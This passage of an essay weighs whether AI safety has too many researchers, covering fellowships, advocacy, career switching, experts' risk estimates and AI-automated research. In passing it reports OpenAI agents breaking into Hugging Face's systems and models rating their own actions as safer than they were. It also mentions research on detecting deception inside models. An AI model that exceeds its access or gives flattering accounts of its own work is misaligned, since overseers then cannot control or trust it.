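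The programmes have started to expand beyond research. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists tracks in policy and governance, systems security, and founding organisations and building the field, alongside its research tracks. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists several newer programmes, including a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. Both grew out of a residency for non-researchers who want to build the field. They are too new for anyone to know whether their graduates find jobs.

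### The topics researchers choose

A similar complaint applies within technical research, where many people work on the same few topics. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentors' research streams at four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled them by theme. Garg, who had spent months applying for work in AI safety, mostly without success, came to see each project as a bet by senior people on what the next researchers should learn. This view is useful because a fellowship project shapes what someone can do for years afterwards, whereas a published paper reflects a choice already made.

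Interpretability has long had a large share of these bets. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to support mentors in governance. Interpretability also accounts for about a third of the safety papers that Silva counted. One likely reason is that a beginner can study the inside of a small, freely available model in three months, without access to a company's best systems. That makes interpretability a convenient subject for a fellowship, but it doesn't show that it is the most important one.

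Counts by theme can mislead, though, because one project can have several labels. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, including one on detecting signs of deception inside a model and stopping the model before it acts. That project is labelled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so it could count once or three times, depending on the method. Such lists also show what mentors offered, not how many fellows worked on each theme, since a popular stream may take several fellows while another takes none.

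### The case for a public movement

Some critics think AI safety needs more than a few extra policy analysts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field spent years trying to influence executives and officials in private, leaving a gap in public debate that lobbyists and populist politicians now fill. A network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors has reported raising more than $75 million. By contrast, a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people.

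Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that the constituencies that organise will shape the law. He would start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because people will turn out for these issues. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* goes further and argues that even an ingenious policy is useless if it has to fit within present politics, and that campaigners should first make a pause in AI development politically plausible.

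There is a political opening for AI regulation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in November that the US midterm elections had favoured candidates who back it. But this could support either side. Voters may reward such candidates because campaigners built support for regulation, or because AI has alarmed people without much help from campaigners.

A public movement also needn't take anyone away from research. John Sherman, who now runs a group that warns the public about extinction, worked in television and video for decades and knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in 2023. His career change did not reduce the number of interpretability researchers. An eight-week fellowship for people who make online videos also recruits people whom the research programmes would never have admitted.

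Leicht opposes the idea in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He notes that some supporters think the public already cares about AI safety, some think it should be taught to care, and others have given up on persuading the powerful. He told Transformer that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns would end up dropping catastrophic risk, because the causes that attract crowds, such as stopping data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks a badly run campaign could waste the field's two main assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

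Sherman's career shows that this danger is real. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public work and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the words. The episode helps explain why organisations hesitate to hire communicators from outside the field, though one person's remarks don't discredit public campaigning.

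### The case for keeping research central

Political success would achieve little without technical knowledge to base laws on. A government can require companies to show that a model won't deceive its operators, but it can't enforce the rule until somebody has a reliable test for deception. A pause in AI development has the same weakness, because the extra time helps only if researchers use it to make AI safer.

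Researchers also have influence that campaigners lack. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that safety researchers inside the leading companies have won significant computing power for alignment work. An organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development, replied that the climate movement had learned not to trust industry. Some critics also worry that companies use safety research as cover while they build more powerful systems. If the critics are right, these researchers' work may do more for the companies' reputations than for safety, but that concerns where researchers should work and has little bearing on how many there should be.

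It is also hard to know which policy work succeeds. A grantmaker quoted in the April survey said that direct advocacy experience is less valuable than people think, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions made a difference and often disagree strongly with one another. The grantmaker had an interest in saying this because they had entered the job early in their career without such experience. Still, researchers usually get some result from an experiment within weeks, while a lobbyist may wait years for a law that would have passed anyway. This faster feedback is a reason for many inexperienced people to start in research, even if some should later leave it.

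### Too many researchers or too few managers

A field can be short of managers without having too many people. In a simple model, a group's output is proportional to R^0.7 × M^0.3, where R is the number of researchers and M is the number of people in management, policy and other supporting roles. A group of 100 produces the most with 70 researchers and 30 others. The table starts from an unbalanced group of 90 researchers and 10 others.

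| Change | Effect on output |
|---|---|
| Add ten researchers | +8% |
| Add ten others | +23% |
| Move 20 researchers into other roles, where they are as good as specialists | +17% |
| Move 20 researchers into other roles, where they are half as good | +3% |

The exponents are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Extra researchers still help, though much less than the people the group lacks. Moving researchers into other jobs is worthwhile only if they do those jobs reasonably well, so the disagreement over the two imagined managers is important. If researchers make adequate managers, as the experienced hiring manager believes, the field can correct much of the imbalance from within. If most researchers who become managers are using their second-best skill, as the essay argues, the field should recruit outsiders instead.

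The evidence is therefore much stronger that AI safety has the wrong mix of roles than that it has too many people. Nearly all critics of the research-heavy training programmes want AI safety to grow, and most of their proposals would bring in more people.

The mix of roles affects whether a particular person should join. While mentors are scarce, a new graduate suited only to research may add so little to AI safety that she would do more good working on pandemics, if that field can supervise her. An experienced head of operations, by contrast, could be worth more to AI safety now than several additional researchers.

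## Why individual researchers work on AI risk anyway

A researcher can think that AI risk takes up too much of her community's talent and still be right to work on it. If too many people are working on a problem, some of them should move to another, but she isn't necessarily one of them. Her decision depends on whether she would do more good by staying or leaving, given what everyone else is doing.

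Suppose a machine-learning engineer would do 10 units of good a year in AI safety or 2 in biosecurity, while a project manager who used to run a laboratory would do 4 in AI safety or 3 in biosecurity. If AI safety then became so crowded that each did half as much good there, the manager would do 2 units in AI safety and should leave for biosecurity, where she would still do 3. The engineer would still do 5 units in AI safety, so she should stay even if both agree that the field has too many people.

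This reasoning is easy to abuse. If 100 people agree that 20 of them should leave, but each believes she is among the 80 best suited to stay, nobody will leave. A job offer from another field, or the frank opinion of a supervisor with nothing to gain, is better evidence of fit than the researcher's own impression.

The case for working on AI risk also depends on what a researcher would do otherwise. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (August 2019), Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought people should put a lot of effort into AI safety. But he thought a typical AI researcher might give up less by doing so than someone already dedicated to doing as much good as possible. The case for joining is therefore weakest for the people Hanson and other critics have in mind, who would do something valuable elsewhere.

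### Optimists who did the work anyway

Gleave was one of several researchers whom AI Impacts interviewed that year because they were fairly hopeful about AI. These researchers worked on AI safety even though they did not expect disaster.

Paul Christiano, then on OpenAI's safety team, used a short calculation to explain why he worked on AI risk in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He guessed that failure to align AI would make the future 10 percent worse on average, and that good preparation might cut that to 5 percent. Because so few people worked on the problem, he thought one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of that five-point improvement. That is 1/20,000 of the future's value, which he called "a good deal".

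The one in 20,000 is one person's part in preventing the danger, which would be small in any project with a thousand workers. The danger itself is not tiny in this argument, unlike the probabilities that Cegłowski made fun of. The argument also works without counting future generations, although Christiano took their importance for granted. If the 10 percent were the chance that everyone alive dies, a one in 20,000 chance of preventing that would be worth about 400,000 lives.

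Christiano said he had made up the 10 percent and would give different figures if asked again. He also assumed that a newcomer contributes as much as the average person in a field of a thousand. If every doubling of the field does the same amount of good, the thousandth person contributes only about a seventh of the average, which would still save nearly 60,000 lives. A more serious doubt is whether a typical researcher reduces the risk at all, which nobody has measured.

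Rohin Shah, another Berkeley doctoral student, was more hopeful still. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated a roughly 90 percent chance that AI systems will not wipe out humanity in pursuit of their own goals, even if people worried about the long-run future make no special effort to prevent it. He thought things would probably still be fine if the AI safety field vanished. He expected AI to improve gradually, so researchers would see smaller failures first and correct them.

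Shah did not say why he worked in the field anyway, but his remaining 10 percent is about as large as Christiano's, so the same calculation would apply. He also said that 90 percent felt too confident, and that he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70 percent if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. He chose his topic partly for practical reasons. For a while he had seen no research that seemed useful for solving alignment, so he mostly tried to get other AI researchers to think about how systems would work with people. He had begun to see better options but had to finish his thesis first.

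Gleave gave a 10 percent chance that AI safety is so hard that probably nothing can be done, and a 20 to 30 percent chance that developers will solve it anyway unless they are completely careless. That left 60 to 70 percent for cases in which the field's work might make a difference. He thought the traditional arguments for AI risk justified working on it, but they did not convince him that disaster was likely.

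All three are still in the field. Gleave co-founded and runs the research organisation FAR.AI. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety* describes the conversation with him as cautiously optimistic. Shah leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He told Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment probably won't happen by default, and that researchers can already work on the underlying problems.

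Christiano has become much more worried. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people at 10 to 20 percent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*. By November 2026 he put the chance of disaster at 50 percent if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He was answering a different question in 2019, so these figures don't measure the change exactly.

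### Neglect and rare skills

In 2019 Christiano called alignment a problem "almost no one cares about", and said this was why a thousand people might be able to halve the risk. Neglect is a weaker reason to join today, because the technical field grew about sixfold between 2018 and 2025. If returns are logarithmic, a newcomer in 2025 added about a sixth of what she would have added in 2018. If her estimate of the danger rose from 10 to 50 percent over the same period, the two changes nearly cancel out, but if it stayed at 10 percent, her case for joining is much weaker than it was.

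Having rare skills is a better reason to join. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, told Business Insider in August 2026 that her organisation was short of talent, not money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. If METR spent all of that on salaries, it could pay 141 people the top salary for a year, about four times its present staff.

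金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a fuller account of the interview, in Chinese, says Barnes would ideally make METR many times larger. One of her researchers, Neev Parikh, said the talent shortage limited the questions they could study, and that he would be delighted if the field had ten times as many people.

Employers nearly always want more good applicants, and these two would benefit if more people trained for the work. Still, METR is offering half a million dollars a year, which makes its complaint more believable than one from an organisation that pays badly. That salary shows that people who can independently evaluate the most advanced models are valuable. A graduate who hopes to become one of them in three years can't assume her work will be worth as much, and METR can't hire her now.

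### Influence, interest and ordinary usefulness

Gleave thought a few extra people could have an unusually large effect if they persuaded other AI researchers to take safety more seriously. He complained that the field was almost obsessed with flashy results and paid little attention to making systems reliable. A researcher who persuades ten colleagues to change what they work on may do more good that way than through her own experiments.

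But Gleave did not know whether anyone can deliberately change what a research community studies, and he wanted somebody to investigate it. The steep rise in safety papers since then fits his hope but doesn't settle the question, because chatbots and their failures would have drawn researchers to the subject anyway. Influence can also do harm, because if early researchers choose the wrong topic, the students they attract will spend years on it too.

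Intellectual interest is a more personal reason. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment and thought the company was not the best place for it. People tend to work harder and longer on questions they enjoy, so interest is part of personal fit. But enjoying a question is not evidence that its answer will be useful, and it may make a researcher slower to notice that the question no longer matters.

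Some researchers also expect their work to be useful even if their picture of the future is wrong. Christiano thought that different kinds of AI would share many of the same safety problems. He also thought that research on his main approach would probably be useful even if human-level AI looked nothing like the systems of the time (Bergal, 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). Work on making AI do what people want may also improve ordinary products, as early work on learning from human preferences did.

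However, companies will pay for whatever improves their products. Gleave said that most of the research relevant to AI safety came from people who had never heard of the field, such as engineers trying to get a robot to do a task properly. The more useful safety research is to a company today, the more likely it is that somebody else would have done it. The argument is therefore strongest for work that is useful in many possible futures but brings in no money soon.

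### The appeal of November 2026

Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, used to hedge when friends in other causes asked whether they should switch to AI safety, but she no longer does. She wrote *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety* for people who already think superintelligence may be only a year or two away. In it, she asks those in global health and animal welfare to make a plan within the week and apply for several jobs before Christmas, and says that 2027 could be the last year in which most people can affect what happens.

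The case for hurrying rests on a calculation by Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on projects that would help if little time is left. If only a year remains and switching takes three months, a person has nine useful months. Each month of delay would then cut the good they could still do by more than 10 percent.

The calculation is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on how much time is left. The table repeats the calculation for longer periods and for a switch that takes eight months, the time one senior applicant spent on a single hiring process.

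| Time left | Cost of a month's delay if switching takes three months | Cost if switching takes eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 25% |
| 2 years | 5% | 6% |
| 5 years | 2% | 2% |
| 10 years | 1% | 1% |

A short deadline also makes switching less worthwhile. Someone who stays in global health will do twelve months of useful work in the coming year. If she resigns today and takes three months to find a job in AI safety, she will do nine, so her work there has to be at least a third more valuable per month. If she has only a one in five chance of finding a job, her work has to be nearly seven times as valuable.

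A researcher can avoid most of this risk by keeping her current job until she has an offer. Rodriguez also recommends small first steps, such as one application, one conversation or one evening of reading. Rodriguez got this advice from Calum Best, who delayed his move from global health to AI safety for two years because the decision seemed so big.

Rodriguez says AI safety organisations are short of suitable people, but she warns that applicants may hear nothing back and that people often give up once they see how much work switching takes. She suggests that applicants prove their ability by building something. A colleague of hers got his job after he built a platform that matched people with roles in AI safety. She also discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' largest funders and supports some of the groups she recommends.

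Rodriguez's appeal reaches thousands of people, so it is partly a proposal about how the whole movement should divide its members among causes. Each reader working in animal welfare may correctly judge that the cause could manage if they left. But if most of the experienced ones leave, the cause will lose people it can't replace. Rodriguez tells them they can return to their old work if the world gets through this period. That is true of many careers, but an animal charity that closes in 2027 may not exist for them to return to in 2029.

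This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a researcher who believes humanity may have only a year left. If she thinks ten years is more likely, the table gives her little reason to hurry, and she can take time to find out whether she is suited to the work.

### Leaving because the work seems unnecessary

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, made the opposite choice. He quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. He thinks current methods will be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

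He gave two main reasons. The first is that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they already understand human values fairly well. Researchers once feared they would have to teach those values to a system that had learned only by trial and error. He also thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their failures. He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly.

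In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, also became more optimistic. He cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment makes no further progress. If each researcher can still remove the same fraction of the risk, this makes her work about one-seventh as valuable. That could easily make another cause the better choice for some people, although a 5 percent chance of extinction would still be one of the largest dangers in the world.

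Several researchers told Transformer or wrote elsewhere that the hardest part of the work is still ahead. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to fail once models are superhuman. He also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and that it could fall to 7 percent with international coordination and much more spending on safety.

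Garriga-Alonso's argument also has a gap, because a model can understand what people want and still do something else, as OpenAI's agents did a few months later when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. He could reply that everyone survived and researchers learned from it, as he predicted. But that reply, like Hanson's trust in ordinary incentives, holds only while failures stay small and visible. Garriga-Alonso also argues against only one kind of research, so someone who accepts his argument could still test models for dangerous abilities, improve the companies' security or work on regulation.

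More recent estimates are less reassuring. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is over 10 percent. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10 percent not unreasonable. The AI researcher Gary Marcus worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible way for humanity to go extinct soon.

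Some people leave because they think the danger is too great. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that same month, saying that it and OpenAI, his former employer, were "gambling with our lives", as Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* reports. A day later, OpenAI announced that Christiano had joined the board of its non-profit foundation. He said the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that if OpenAI rose to the occasion, "we could significantly reduce risk", according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Both men thought the danger was serious, but believing that doesn't settle where a person can do the most to reduce it.

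### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of a new safety researcher's work. Given a description and some supervision, they can code an experiment, run it and plot the results. METR found that AI progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

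If AI only makes people more productive, it may hardly change the value of one more researcher. If everyone in AI safety gets four times as much done, a newcomer will too, but she will join a field that already produces four times as much. If returns are logarithmic, the two effects cancel, because only the percentage she adds to the total matters. In the earlier allocation formula, multiplying productivity by m multiplies the value of the next person by m^(1−η), so a fourfold gain doubles her value if η is 0.5 and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

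If AI can do safety research by itself, a human adds much less. One more person joining 1,000 researchers increases the total work by 0.1%, but if AI systems are also doing the work of 9,000 researchers, the increase is only 0.01%. A researcher would therefore contribute most in the years before automation, which is another reason to start soon and not to spend four of those years on a doctorate.

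The leading companies are counting on this kind of automation. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Leike, who co-led the team responsible for this, still hopes to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that those researchers trust more than themselves to do it. He thinks this is much easier than aligning a superhuman system directly.

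Trust is the main obstacle. Transformer describes a study in which language models rated their own actions as safer and more correct than they were. Users have also found that a model may miss an obvious mistake in its own work until someone asks about it. Training can make this worse by penalising a model for pointing out its own faults. If such a model helps train its successor, it may pass on errors that nobody notices.

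As long as people have to check the results AI systems produce, checking may limit progress more than producing results does. If ten people can each check ten results a week, the field gains at most 100 reliable results a week, even if AI systems produce 10,000. An eleventh checker would raise that limit by 10 percent, however much more the AI systems produce. Automation would therefore make researchers who are good at finding errors more valuable.

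Somebody also has to make sure that the companies carry out their plans. Ajeya Cotra and Wiblin discussed moving AI labour at the critical moment from building more powerful systems to working on safety. No company has said what fraction it would move, and competition may tempt them all to keep it small. An employee, a regulator or a board member may be able to change that, so some of the most valuable work left for people may not be research.

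### Status, pay and social pressure

Hanson has a less flattering explanation of why people choose AI risk. He told AI Impacts that academia is mainly about "credentialing impressiveness", so scholars neglect important topics that give them no chance to show off. AI risk may suit them because it offers new concepts and theorems to work on, whether or not anyone needs the results. He also said that AI risk enthusiasts shame everyone into calling it the priority. As one of the field's careful critics, he has a personal stake in his other complaint, that people in the field would rather answer a famous critic's offhand remark than a less famous critic's careful argument.

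His account fits the recent growth of the field, which has become much more respectable since 2019. It fits the earliest researchers less well, because most machine-learning specialists thought the subject strange. But a small community can have its own kind of prestige, and the people whose opinions mattered most to early alignment researchers may well have admired their work.

Pay can help explain why a researcher prefers AI safety to animal welfare, but not why she would turn down a better-paid job making AI more capable. AI safety pays very well compared with animal charities. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that its salaries are close to those at AI companies, but that it offers no shares, so a researcher who wanted only money would probably choose a company.

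Several people in the field have given up professional advantages. Garriga-Alonso left a job he could presumably have kept, and Coxon resigned from one of the world's most successful AI companies. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a humanities graduate, became absorbed in AI risk in 2023, around the time she heard Hinton's warnings. She later spent a year in communications at the UK's AI Security Institute. She told Shapira, in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, that she left so she could speak freely. Salary doesn't easily explain these choices, but attention might help explain Coxon's, since her resignation post got more than 125 million views.

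Social pressure can be sincere. Rodriguez says she would like to work normal hours and think about having a second child, but couldn't live with herself if she spent what may be the last year that way. Listeners who have trusted her podcast for years will probably feel this more strongly than the calculation about delay. They can check the calculation, but they can't learn from feeling guilty how much time is left or whether they would be good at the work.

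Ideally, Gleave said, everyone would agree on the probabilities and then divide up the work, with some people taking areas they thought less promising because few others were working on them. But people find that very hard, and prefer to believe they are working on the best thing. A field may therefore benefit from members who overrate their own topics, because together they will cover more topics. For the same reason, outsiders should be careful when researchers say how important their own work is.

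Work done for any of these motives can still be useful. A scientist who wants to impress her colleagues may find a reliable test for deception. The motives do more harm when the most impressive topic isn't the most useful one, because talented people are then drawn to less useful work.

Fellowships could also test whether jobs shape beliefs by asking accepted and narrowly rejected applicants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then asking again two years later. If the fellows' estimates rose much more, working in the field would be changing what people believe, through either better information or social pressure. Having both groups forecast specific events in AI would help to tell which, because better information should make the fellows' forecasts more accurate.
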